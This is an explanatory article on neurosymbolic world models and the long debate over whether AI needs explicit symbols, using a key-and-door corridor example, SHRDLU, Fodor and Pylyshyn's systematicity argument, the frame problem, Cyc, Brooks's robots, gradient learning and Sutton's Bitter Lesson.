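# Neurosymbolic World Models: The Dispute over Symbols and Neural Networks in AI

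## Symbols, neural networks and world models

Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence is a branch of AI research that combines neural networks, which learn from data, with explicit symbols such as rules, programs and databases. A neurosymbolic world model uses this combination to predict what will happen next in an environment if an agent acts in a given way. Since the 1980s, researchers have disagreed over whether a machine needs explicit symbols to represent the world or whether a neural network with enough data can do without them.

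A symbolic system stores knowledge as discrete, readable structures (rules, logical statements, program code, database entries) and works on them with explicit operations, such as looking up an entry or applying a rule when its conditions are met. An ordinary chess program is a symbolic system, so a programmer can find the line of code that governs the bishop and change it.

A neural network consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. A training program sets the weights. It feeds in an example, compares the network's output with the right answer, shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this until the outputs are good. What the network learns about bishops in chess, for example, is spread across its weights rather than written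 in a single line of code. Large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn in this way from vast amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Connectionism is the view that such networks can explain intelligence, or produce it, without separate symbolic machinery.

A neurosymbolic, or hybrid, system divides its work between a neural network and a symbolic system. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) apply the term both to small networks with logical rules built in and to LLMs that call a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof.

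That leaves the world model. In its technical sense it is a function from a state and an action to the next state:

s′ = f(s, a)

Here s is the current state of the environment, a is an action the agent might take, and s′ is the state that would follow. Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning (the modern practice of training networks with many layers), uses the same three terms, "state, action, next state", in his conversation with James Manyika of Google, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). According to the survey *World Models* (2026), the action separates a world model from other predictors. A weather forecast predicts tomorrow's state, but not what would happen if the forecaster did something different. When chance plays a part, the function returns a probability for each possible next state instead of a single state.

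### Craik's small-scale model

The idea of a world model is older than AI. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that thinking works by running a model of events. He broke the process into three steps: translate the outside event into symbols, reason from those symbols to others, then translate the result back into the world. An engineer who works out on paper that a bridge will bear a train follows these steps, and avoids the cost of building bridges to test them. Craik wrote that if an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions in its head, it can try out alternatives, choose the best and react to situations before they arise.

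Craik allowed a model to look nothing like the thing it models. One of his examples is Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that combines oscillations as the sea does. He called this kind of modelling "symbolism", a term he used broadly enough to include the positions of gears and patterns of activity in nerves, so both sides of the later dispute can claim him as a predecessor. His three steps also help show where each side is strong.

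### A corridor with a key and a locked door

Take a corridor of five cells in a row, numbered 1 to 5. An agent starts in cell 2. A key lies in cell 1, a locked door stands between cells 3 and 4, and the agent has to reach cell 5. It has four actions: left, right, pick up and unlock. Three facts describe any moment, namely the agent's cell, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open. (The key-and-door puzzle in *Hierarchical Neuro-Symbolic Decision Transformer* (2025) has the same three, on a 5 × 5 grid.)

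A symbolic world model of the corridor needs four rules:

1. Left and right move the agent one cell, unless a wall or the closed door is in the way.
2. Pick up gives the agent the key if the agent is in the key's cell.
3. Unlock opens the door if the agent holds the key and stands next to the door.
4. Whatever no rule changes stays as it was.

The last rule looks idle. Without it, though, the model leaves open whether an agent that steps to the right still has the key.

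A network can learn to do the same job from recorded moves. Someone lets the agent wander and logs each move as a triple of state, action and next state. Training then adjusts the network's weights until it correctly predicts the next state from the state and action. The corridor has eleven reachable states: three cells without the key, three with the key and the door still shut, and five with the door open. With four actions in each state, there are 44 cases. A network with a few hundred weights can fit all 44 exactly, without anyone writing rules about doors. At this size the two models give identical predictions.

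The agent can use either model to plan before it moves. A planning program starts from the present state and applies all four actions inside the model. Left leads to cell 1, right leads to cell 3, and the other two change nothing. The program then applies the four actions to each new state and repeats the process, dropping any state it has already reached, until it finds one with the agent in cell 5. The actions that led there form the plan, which starts with a step away from the goal: left, pick up, right, right, unlock, right, right.

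An agent can also reach cell 5 without a model if it stores the right action for every state ("in cell 2 without the key, go left"). Researchers call this set of stored actions a policy. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026), a tutorial for roboticists, stresses that a world model is not a policy. A world model can't choose actions until somebody adds a planner, but it can be reused when the goal changes. If the goal moves to cell 3, the old policy sends the agent the wrong way, while the model still works. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, however, had given up on internal models by the late 1980s, arguing that "the world is its own best model" (quoted in Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*).

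### The same corridor with 500 cells

If the corridor grows to 500 cells, with the door between cells 300 and 301, only two numbers in the symbolic model need to change, the corridor's length and the door's position. The rules stay the same. The number of states rises from eleven to 1,100, but the planner quickly finds the shortest plan, which is 502 moves long.

If the network's input has one slot for each of five cells, it cannot represent cell 137. If its designer had instead entered the position as a single number, the network would accept cell 137, but its training would have fixed its behaviour only for cells 1 to 5. Countless functions agree on those five cells and differ beyond them. "Add one when moving right" is one of these functions, and nothing in the training records favours it over the others. Grids suit this kind of test because an experimenter can make them any size, which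 is one of the reasons *How language models extrapolate outside the training data* (2024) gives for using them.

Errors also accumulate over long plans. To predict the end of a 502-move plan, the model has to feed its own predictions back into itself 502 times. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models that work in text, cites a study in which LLMs predicted the next state of simple text environments with about 99% accuracy. If errors are independent and nothing corrects them, a model with 99% accuracy per step has less than a 1% chance of getting through 502 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy the chance is about 60%, whereas correct rules stay accurate however many steps they are applied for.

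But the comparison favours the rules, because the person who wrote them already understood corridors. A fairer test would train the network on corridors of many lengths, or use a network that applies the same weights to every cell and its neighbours. Marra and colleagues point to Neural Logic Machines, networks whose wiring imitates logical rules and which, after training on small cases of sorting and graph reasoning, also worked on larger ones. They also cite a system trained jointly with symbolic rules that did better than plain networks when disks were added to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. In both cases the designers had built in some of the structure beforehand, which someone on the symbolic side would say is their point. Rules can also be incomplete. If the real door swings shut after ten seconds and nobody wrote a rule for that, the model will get it wrong every time.

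### The same corridor through a camera

If the agent in the five-cell example receives a camera image instead of the three facts, the four rules have nothing to work on. A colour picture of 200 by 200 pixels is a list of 120,000 numbers, and none of them stands for the key. Rule 2 applies if the agent is in the key's cell, but the picture isn't divided into cells. *PoE-World* (2025), whose world models are programs, describes the same limit: "Symbolic programs expect symbolic inputs". An engineer could write code that finds the key by its colour and outline, but it would fail if the lights were dimmed or the key were replaced with one of a different shape.

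The network handles 120,000 numbers by the same method as a dozen, though it needs to be bigger and to train on more footage. It learns from the footage what matters in the picture. LeCun recalls that within eighteen months of the first papers on deep learning for speech, practically every speech recogniser on a mobile phone contained a neural network, and that image recognition made the same shift in 2013.

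Predicting pixels is also hard for neural networks. Shadows and sensor noise change from frame to frame in ways no model can predict, and LeCun argues that nobody knows how to give a useful probability distribution over all possible next frames. His design, JEPA, therefore predicts a learned summary of the next frame that leaves out unpredictable details.

In Craik's terms, the long corridor tests the reasoning step and the camera tests the translation step. The four rules handle the reasoning perfectly but do none of the translation. The network can translate, but nobody can be sure how far its reasoning extends. Both camps had a point, and each tended to illustrate it with the half of the problem that favored its approach.

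The obvious remedy is to split the work between a neural network and fixed rules. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) does this in a setting very like the corridor. One of its two test games has two rooms, a door that opens when the agent steps on a button, and lava. A network, the encoder, turns each picture into a table of numbers between 0 and 1, such as how true it is that the agent is in row 1, column 2. Fixed rules then predict the next state. For example, if the agent is in that cell, the action is "right" and there is no wall in the next cell, then the agent will be in the next cell. Only the encoder learns, and it does so without labels for the cells, using only labels for each recorded game as a whole, such as whether the agent ever reached the goal.

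Andreoni and colleagues compared their model with a purely neural world model that received a reward signal at every frame. Their model identified the objects much more accurately, even far into an imagined future, and planned more reliably in both familiar and changed settings. When the door's behaviour changes, a person replaces the rules and leaves the encoder unchanged.

This is good evidence that the division of labour works when the rules are known. Andreoni and colleagues supplied complete, correct rules for a game with no chance or hidden parts, and nobody has such rules for a kitchen. The mapping from pictures to symbols can also be wrong while still satisfying the rules. One of their rules says that if the agent tries to move right but stays where it is, there is a wall to its right. The encoder could satisfy this rule by not placing the agent anywhere, since the "if" part would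 then never hold, so they had to block the training signal from that part. Marra and colleagues give a starker case, in which a network sees three pictures of digits and is required only to make the first two add up to the third. It can do this by labelling every picture 0.

### Explicit and latent world models

The four corridor rules are an explicit world model, because its objects and rules are written in a form that people can read, run and edit. The network trained on camera footage is a latent world model. It turns each image into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and predicts the next vector from the current one and an action.

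Planning also works with latent models. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the agent encodes pictures of the present and the goal, runs a candidate sequence of actions through the model, scores the predicted final vector against the goal, adjusts the sequence and repeats. The vector also has to hold more than the current picture. An agent that picked up a key twenty frames ago looks the same as one that never found it, so a latent state that only compressed the latest frame could not reliably predict whether a locked door will open. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) includes this requirement in its definition of a latent state, along with change over time and sensitivity to actions. However, nobody can look at the vector and identify the part that represents the key.

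People who agree that AI needs world models often mean opposite things by the term, as do LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of relying on neural networks alone. *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (Marcus, 2025) defines a world model as a persistent, stable and updatable representation of some set of things. Its examples include a database of people and their addresses, and the board inside Alan Turing's chess program of the 1940s. LeCun wants the machine to search in an abstract, continuous space that it has learned for itself. In *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun* (2026), Marcus sided with LeCun over his departure from Meta and praised his interest in world models, but described what LeCun was building as "just another opaque, uninterpretable neural network". Marcus insists that the knowledge in a world model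 has to be explicit and directly retrievable.

Commercial use has stretched the term further. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, notes that the term now covers a video generator with beautiful but impossible flames, a language model improvising a game, and a physics engine that simulates combustion. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one. LeCun said on a podcast that the phrase was becoming a "buzzword", according to the Associated Press' *'Godmother of AI' and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026).

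Some systems are partly explicit and partly latent. Given the sentence "the agent is in cell 3 with the key and unlocks the door", an LLM can write out the next state in plain English. Anyone can read the state, but the rule that produced it is hidden in the weights. Li and colleagues distinguish this from the case where the LLM writes the rules as code and a computer runs them, so that a neural network produces an explicit model.

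Three positions divide the field. Advocates of symbols hold that a machine can reason reliably about the world only with explicit variables and rules, which training on examples alone does not supply. Advocates of learning everything from data hold that a network with enough of the right experience will form whatever internal model it needs, and that hand-built structure is mostly a hindrance. Advocates of hybrids want networks to handle perception and propose answers, and symbolic machinery to track the state, apply the rules and check the results.

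## The case for symbols

For most of AI's first three decades, researchers assumed that an intelligent program works on symbols. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon University turned this assumption into a hypothesis that evidence could refute. Their paper *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976) defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds patterns (symbols), arranges them into larger structures (expressions), and has processes that create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression designates an object if it lets the system affect the object or act in ways that depend on the object. The system can interpret an expression if the expression stands for a process that the system can carry out. In the rule-based model of the corridor, the entry for the key designates the key because it makes the planner's route depend on the key, and the computer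 interprets the unlocking rule when it runs that rule.

Newell and Simon proposed that a symbol system has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" meant that someone could organise any large enough symbol system to act intelligently, and "necessary" meant that anything intelligent, including people, would turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. They supported the claim of sufficiency with examples such as chess programs, which had progressed within ten or fifteen years from only making legal moves to competing with serious amateurs. Their evidence for necessity came from psychology, where researchers recorded people thinking aloud over a puzzle and then wrote symbolic programs to reproduce their steps. They also counted the lack of a rival theory as evidence, so the hypothesis became easier to challenge once a rival appeared.

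Newell and Simon's hypothesis is a claim about the architecture of intelligent machines, beyond the known fact that a general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that someone can specify. Neural networks usually run on digital computers, which are symbol systems, so if that were enough to confirm the hypothesis, no such network could refute it. When a computer runs a chess network, its symbols designate weights and sums, and none of them need designate a bishop. An intelligent network would therefore count against the "necessary" half of the hypothesis, unless analysis found something inside it that worked as a symbol for a bishop.

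### SHRDLU picks up a block

Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, written at MIT, was an impressive early program of this kind. It conversed in typed English about toy blocks, pyramids and a box, which a simulated robot arm moved around on a screen. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) describes its explicit world model. Every object has a name, such as B1, and a database lists its type, colour, size and coordinates, what it supports and whether its top is clear.

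Winograd's sample conversation opens with the command "pick up a big red block". The only big red block in the scene has a green block on top of it. The following steps lead from the sentence to the changed database.

1. The grammar programs identify a command, with "pick up" as its verb and "a big red block" as its object.
2. The programs that handle meaning turn the verb into a goal and the object into a description (a block, red, big). They don't yet choose a block, because a careless choice might be one that is holding up a tower. A separate routine searches the database for a block that fits the description and, if possible, supports nothing. When no block meets every preference, the routine gives up the preferences one by one but keeps the description.
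3. The planner works backwards. To pick up the red block the hand must grasp it, and to grasp it the hand needs a clear top. The database lists the green block as resting on the red one, so the planner adopts a new goal of getting rid of the green block. It uses the stored sizes and coordinates to find a free space, trying the table first. Then it plans how to grasp the green block, with the same procedure that it had already begun for the red one.
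4. The arm moves only once the plan is complete. If a step fails during planning, the planner backs up and tries something else, such as a different place for the green block.
5. Each time a block's coordinates change, small procedures correct the facts that depend on them. They erase the statement that the red block supports the green one, enter the green block's new support and record that the red block's top is clear. The database also gains a record of the event, with its start, its end and the reason for it.

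SHRDLU then prints "OK". Winograd reported that a sentence took between 5 and 20 seconds.

SHRDLU could use its stored goals to explain its actions. When Winograd asked why it had moved a pyramid, and then kept asking why it had done that, it gave the goal behind each step until it replied "because you asked me to". He also told it that a "steeple" is a stack containing two green cubes and a pyramid. It replied that there were no steeples in the scene and, on request, built one. SHRDLU needed only that one-sentence definition, and no training examples, to recognise and build a steeple.

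Winograd kept SHRDLU's world simple. Blocks cannot rotate, and each one rests on whatever lies directly below its centre of gravity, so the model cannot handle even a simple bridge on two supports. SHRDLU also starts with a complete and correct list of what is on the table, so it does not have to identify objects from camera images.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland and their colleagues published a two-volume work that presented neural networks as a general theory of the mind. Two years later the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn replied with what is still the best-known argument for symbols. Their argument was about the human mind, not AI products.

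Fodor and Pylyshyn noted in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that both sides saw the mind as representing the world. A symbolic theory, they argued, needs representations with parts and processes that respond to those parts, but not explicit rules for every behaviour. For example, a symbolic machine can infer "A" from "A and B" with a rule that writes down the first part of any expression of that form. The expression for A is physically part of the expression for "A and B" on the machine's tape. In the kind of network Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, one unit stands for "A and B" and a connection from it switches on another unit that stands for A. The first unit has no part that stands for A. The labels are only for the reader, and swapping them would not change how the network runs.

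Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument begins with productivity, the ability of people with finite brains to understand an unlimited number of new sentences. Anyone who can follow "the dog that chased the cat" can also follow "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat that lived in Jack's house". A mind can do this if it builds thoughts out of parts and can put one thought inside another. Rumelhart and McClelland had denied that the ability is unlimited, since hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that this sentence overloads memory, as a long sum does, and that people do better with more time or with pencil and paper. But they did not want their argument to depend on an unlimited ability that nobody can observe, so they moved to a weaker premise.

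That premise is systematicity, the link between abilities by which anyone who can understand "Ann loves Bob" can also understand "Bob loves Ann". A tourist who memorises a phrase book has no such link, because learning one phrase teaches nothing about the next. Native speakers never know their language in this way. Fodor and Pylyshyn extended the point to thought, inference and animals. They were "prepared to bet" that an animal that can learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle can also learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger than the square.

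Systematicity is easy to explain if thoughts have parts. "Ann loves Bob" and "Bob loves Ann" have the same three parts, combined by the same rule, so a mind that can think one can think the other. In a network whose units have no parts, a unit for the first thought can exist without a unit for the second. The same design would allow a mind that infers "A" from "A and B" but not from "A and B and C". No such minds exist, so Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind is not a network of this kind.

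On this argument, connectionists cannot explain systematicity if their representations lack parts, but if they build in parts and operations that respond to them, they have a symbolic system that runs on network hardware. Fodor and Pylyshyn had no objection to that second outcome, since brains consist of neurons and the circuits of an ordinary computer are also networks of elements that switch one another on. But connectionism would then be a theory of the hardware and no longer a rival to the symbolic theory of thought. They also mentioned a more modest option, in which networks handle only those mental processes that amount to statistical inference.

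### Partial systematicity and trained systematicity

Critics have questioned whether people are as systematic as the argument requires. Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that nobody knows exactly how systematic natural languages are, and idioms are an obvious exception, since knowing "kicked" and "bucket" doesn't tell anyone that "the man kicked the bucket" means he died. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested in 1991 that an animal might well be able to think that a lion wants to eat it without being able to think that it wants to eat the lion. Adults also sometimes confuse who did what to whom. In experiments that the psychologist Fernanda Ferreira published in 2003, students who heard sentences like "the dog was bitten by the man" sometimes named the dog as the biter.

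Fodor and Pylyshyn distinguish between what people know and what they manage at a given moment. This distinction can explain the students' mistakes, because the same students would presumably get the sentence right on a second reading. It works less well for the lion, since nobody has shown that the animal is capable of the missing thought. People also err towards what usually happens in the world, as a system that learns from statistics would. Even so, the core of the premise holds, because people do swap Ann and Bob without effort, and a phrase-book theory of the mind cannot explain that.

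A second group of critics argued that networks can have structure. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had often tried to represent structure in networks, so the two sides could not really be disagreeing about that. Some of these networks, such as those using Paul Smolensky's tensor products, encode the parts of a sentence in a single vector. Others transform the vector for a whole sentence without first taking it apart, which a conventional symbolic program would not do. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether such models met the challenge. Training offers a more direct answer. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported that a network trained on a stream of small made-up languages learned to recombine new words much as people do.

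Fodor and Pylyshyn already had a reply to results like this. A designer could adopt a policy of adding a unit for "Bob loves Ann" whenever there is one for "Ann loves Bob". The network would then be systematic, but only because of the policy, and the designer could just as easily apply the opposite policy to the same kind of network. They asked for a mechanism that makes every mind systematic. Training resembles the designer's policy, because the same network trained on different examples could turn out unsystematic.

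The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued that the same objection applies to symbols. A symbolic grammar can allow "Ann" only as a subject and "Bob" only as an object, so that it builds "Ann loves Bob" out of parts but cannot produce "Bob loves Ann". Symbols with parts therefore don't guarantee systematicity either, unless the grammar also treats subjects and objects as the same kind of phrase. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite evidence that children always treat them this way, but that does not follow from the use of symbols. Aizawa's point seems right, and it narrows the advantage of symbols over neural networks as an explanation of the human mind.

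For machines, guaranteeing systematic behavior matters more than explaining it. An engineer can read a grammar or the corridor rules and see that they cover every case of a given form, including cell 137. If nothing in a network's design forces it to be systematic, the engineer has to test it, and no finite set of tests covers every case.

### The frame problem

The corridor's last rule, that a fact stays the same unless another rule changes it, hides a difficulty that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. To prove in formal logic that one person could telephone another, they had to add a statement that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number in the directory. Formal logic has no built-in assumption that facts persist, so somebody has to state everything an action leaves unchanged. This is the frame problem. The corridor has four actions and three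 facts, and each action changes one fact, so it needs eight statements such as "unlocking the door does not move the agent". A world with 100 actions and 1,000 facts would need nearly 100,000 such statements.

Programs can avoid most of this work. SHRDLU's database keeps every statement until a procedure erases it, though Winograd had to write a procedure for each indirect effect, such as a block's top becoming clear. In logic, a general rule that things stay the same unless something changes them can allow unintended conclusions. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed this in the 1980s with a story in which someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a victim. The rule allows the expected ending, but it also allows one in which the gun unloads during the wait for no stated reason and the victim lives. Each version breaks the rule once, so the rule gives no reason to prefer either. By the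 early 1990s, Raymond Reiter and other logicians had found formulations that work, provided that someone can list every effect of every action.

Anyone can make that list for a corridor, but nobody can make it for a kitchen. A wider problem is working out which of the countless things an agent knows are relevant to a new event. Fodor thought this was the symbolic theory's weakest point. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), he argued that the kind of symbolic computation he had long defended probably could not explain how people judge what is relevant.

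### Cyc

Winograd also wrote that adding separate facts to a program is easy but fitting a new fact into a structured body of knowledge is hard. He wanted a better idea of how to organise knowledge before anyone gave a program much of it. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to give a program a vast store of common sense. It employed people to write down this knowledge in a logical language, even the fact that people don't have electrical parts.

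That statement caused a well-known failure, which Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville retell in their textbook *Deep Learning* (2016). Cyc received a story about a man called Fred shaving with an electric razor. It inferred that Fred-while-shaving had electrical parts, and asked whether he was still a person. The obvious fix is to add a statement about holding things, but that statement will need its own exceptions. Lenat's team also divided the knowledge into separate contexts, so that a statement could be true in one and false in another.

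By the time Lenat died in 2023, Cyc had grown to tens of millions of statements and had taken well over a thousand person-years of work. It had found some commercial and government users, but it had not reached Lenat's goal of doing most of its own learning by reading. This is strong evidence against writing common sense by hand, but weaker evidence against symbols, since Newell and Simon's hypothesis does not specify who or what must write them.

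### Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks went beyond the complaint about labour and doubted that a robot needs the model at all. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) he proposed building robots from layers of simple behaviours that each connect sensors directly to motors. One layer steers away from obstacles, another makes the robot wander, and a third sends it towards distant places, but none of them maintains a description of the room.

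His group at MIT built a robot called Herbert that collected empty drink cans from offices. The program that drove Herbert up to a can sent the arm no signal when it arrived. The arm began to reach when its own program detected that the wheels had stopped turning, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. If a person took the can away, Herbert had no record to correct. The frame problem does not arise for such a robot, since it carries no facts forward from one moment to the next. Brooks also argued from evolution, which took billions of years to produce creatures that move and react well, and comparatively little time after that to produce reasoning. He inferred that reasoning must be fairly simple once the rest is in place.

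A robot of this kind would struggle in the corridor. It could not tell from the locked door that the key was in the other direction, so it would find the key only by wandering. An engineer could add a reflex that sends it left whenever it has no key, but the engineer would then be using a model of the corridor to choose the robot's action. Wandering is also dangerous where mistakes are permanent, which was Craik's reason for trying actions out in the head.

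Brooks later applied the idea on a larger scale at iRobot, which he co-founded. Its first Roomba vacuum cleaner, released in 2002, kept no map. It covered a floor by spiralling, following walls and turning away from whatever it bumped into, and it sold in the millions. In 2015 the company released a Roomba that builds a map as it goes, so it can clean a whole storey and return to where it left off after recharging.

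## The case for learning everything from data

Brooks wanted robots to do without an internal model. Most connectionists kept the idea of a model but expected training to produce it, along with any symbols it might need.

### Distributed representation

Fodor and Pylyshyn aimed their argument at networks with one unit per thought. Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, favoured distributed representation, in which a concept is a pattern of activity across many units and each unit takes part in many concepts. Twenty on/off units can represent twenty concepts if each concept has its own unit, but more than a million if each has its own pattern.

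Patterns also let a network generalise without a rule. If the patterns for "spaniel" and "terrier" share most of their active units, the weight changes that teach a network that spaniels chase cats will also push it towards concluding that terriers do. The pattern for "teapot" has little in common with either, so those changes hardly affect what the network concludes about teapots. In a symbolic database, somebody would have to enter that both animals are dogs and that dogs chase cats. However, because different patterns use the same weights, new learning can damage old knowledge.

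Hinton showed in 1986 that a network can learn such patterns on its own. He trained a small network on facts about two invented families, one English and one Italian, with family trees of the same shape. Each fact linked two people by a relation, such as Colin, mother, Victoria. The input had one unit for each of the 24 people, but the next layer had only six units to describe a person, so the network could not keep a separate unit for everyone. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, it got most of the other four right. Four test cases are weak evidence, but Hinton also found that some of the six units had come to represent nationality, generation or branch of the family, although he had not supplied these categories.

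In a 2015 review of deep learning in *Nature*, Hinton, LeCun and Bengio called for new paradigms to replace "rule-based manipulation of symbolic expressions by operations on large vectors". In the Noema essay *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus quotes the line as an attack on symbols.

### Why learning needs smooth functions

LeCun has a technical reason for preferring vectors. Interviewed for AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, he said that models of reasoning based on logic are discrete and "therefore incompatible with gradient-based learning". The gradient is the list of slopes that shows, for each weight in a network, how much the error would change if that weight went up slightly. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

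new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

This works only if a small change in a weight makes some difference to the error. Slides from IBM Research use the logical "and" to illustrate the difficulty. A unit can compute "p and q" by adding its two inputs (1 for true, 0 for false) and outputting 1 if the sum exceeds 1.5, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the unit first multiplies each input by a weight, and both weights are 0.6, which is too low. When p and q are both true, the sum is 1.2 and the unit wrongly outputs 0. If the training program raises one weight to 0.61, the sum becomes 1.21 and the output is still 0. The error has not changed, so the slope is zero and gives the program no signal to raise the weights.

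The usual remedy is to replace the sudden jump with a smooth S-shaped curve. With the curve 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the sum minus 1.5, the output at weights of 0.6 is 0.426. Raising one weight to 0.61 lifts it to 0.428. This tiny improvement is enough to show which way to adjust the weight, and thousands of such steps bring the output close to 1. But the IBM slides also point out that values between 0 and 1 break the link with classical logic. If each step in a chain of reasoning passes on its conclusion at a strength of 0.98 and the strengths multiply, the conclusion after fifty steps has a strength of about 0.36, whereas a proper "and" loses no strength over any number of steps.

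The problem gets worse when a symbolic module is in the middle of a larger system. Suppose a camera network outputs scores for "the agent holds the key" and "the agent is next to the door", and a rule module rounds these scores to true or false before it chooses an action. The slope for a weight in the camera network is the product of the slopes along the path from that weight to the final error. The rounding step's slope is zero almost everywhere, so the whole product is zero there, however badly the camera network is doing. LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning raise this objection to Marcus's proposals in Noema's *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*. They write that everyone in deep learning agrees human-like AI has to manipulate symbols, but they dispute whether people have to design the symbols and build in the machinery for manipulating them. The alternative, which LeCun credits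 to Hinton, is to replace symbols with vectors and logic with continuous functions, and to let the network learn both.

The obstacle is real, but "incompatible" overstates it. Engineers can soften the rules during training, as Andreoni and colleagues did with truth values between 0 and 1. They can also train without a gradient through the symbolic part, by running that part, checking the result and making successful outputs more likely. LeCun describes this method in his conversation with Manyika, in which an LLM writes programs or proofs, a computer runs or checks them, and training raises the scores of the good ones. This method needs many more attempts, because a right-or-wrong result carries much less information than a slope for every weight. LeCun (2022) makes the same complaint about learning from rewards in general in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*.

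### The Bitter Lesson

In his blog post *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), claimed that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation had far outperformed methods that build in human knowledge. He attributed this to the falling price of computing. Available computing power hardly changes over the few years of a research project, so researchers who want better results add knowledge of the subject to their method. This helps at first, but progress levels off, and eventually a simpler method that can use much more computing power overtakes theirs.

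Sutton gave four examples. In 1997 the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, combined with learning from self-play. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks outperformed systems programmed to look for edges or cylinders. He concluded that only search and learning seem to scale without limit.

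He also wrote that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or symmetries, and should build in only the methods that let a machine discover such things. On this view, an intelligent agent ought to discover the four corridor rules for itself rather than be given rules that someone else discovered.

People often cite Sutton's essay as a case for neural networks against symbols, but its chess example doesn't fit that reading. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, searched a tree of positions using rules for legal moves that programmers had written, so it was a symbol system by Newell and Simon's definition. It also used chess knowledge, since a grandmaster had helped to tune how it scored positions. *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, a *Nature* feature reprinted in *Scientific American* in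 November 2025, retells the example as a victory for programs that were "simply fed lots of game data", whereas Sutton wrote that learning did not play a big role in the 1997 program. Methods modeled on human strategy lost out, but the winning program still relied on hand-written rules of the game. In chess and Go, a computer that has the rules can also generate as much practice as it needs, which nobody can do for tasks in a kitchen.

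Brooks replied within a week, in *A Better Lesson*, that Sutton had overlooked how much people still put into systems that learn. His main example was the convolutional network, then the standard design for recognising images. If each of the 1,000 units in a layer receives all 120,000 numbers of a 200 by 200 colour picture, the layer needs 120 million weights, and it would have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each part of the picture. A convolutional layer instead slides small filters across the picture, reusing the same weights at every position. A filter covering 5 by 5 pixels has 75 weights. The designer has built in the knowledge that an object can appear anywhere in the frame, and Brooks thought it absurd to make a network learn this from scratch.

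Brooks also argued that networks performed worse where designers had left such knowledge out. One network meant for self-driving cars classified a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know stop signs are red and can recognise a colour under very different lighting. Collecting enough labelled pictures to teach a network the same thing would only move the human work elsewhere, which he called "sleight of hand". He wanted researchers to count everything that goes into a system, including the design work, the data and the electricity. He noted that a self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain.

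Later work on images partly supports both Sutton and Brooks. In 2020 Google researchers introduced the vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and has much less built-in knowledge about position than convolutional networks do. It did worse than those networks when trained on about a million images but better when trained on 300 million, which is the pattern Sutton described. But people still chose the patches, the training data and the rest of the design, as Brooks said they would. Sutton's essay is also less strict than its reputation. It accepts convolution as one of the few notions that modern vision systems need, even though convolution builds in a symmetry and Sutton lists symmetries among the things to leave out.

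Sutton told *Nature* in 2025 that his lesson still applied and that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". The same article gives Stockfish, the best chess program, as a counterexample because it combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowed moves. Stockfish is evidence against a general ban on symbolic parts, but it doesn't refute Sutton's 2019 essay. The essay recommends search, and Stockfish now uses a neural network to evaluate positions, which was the part of the program that used to contain the most human chess knowledge.

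### LeCun's latent world model

Sutton's advice doesn't specify what a machine should learn. LeCun argues that it should learn a world model. In his 2022 paper, he proposes an agent whose modules are all differentiable, so gradients can be computed through the whole system. Separate modules perceive, predict, score how bad a situation is, and propose actions.

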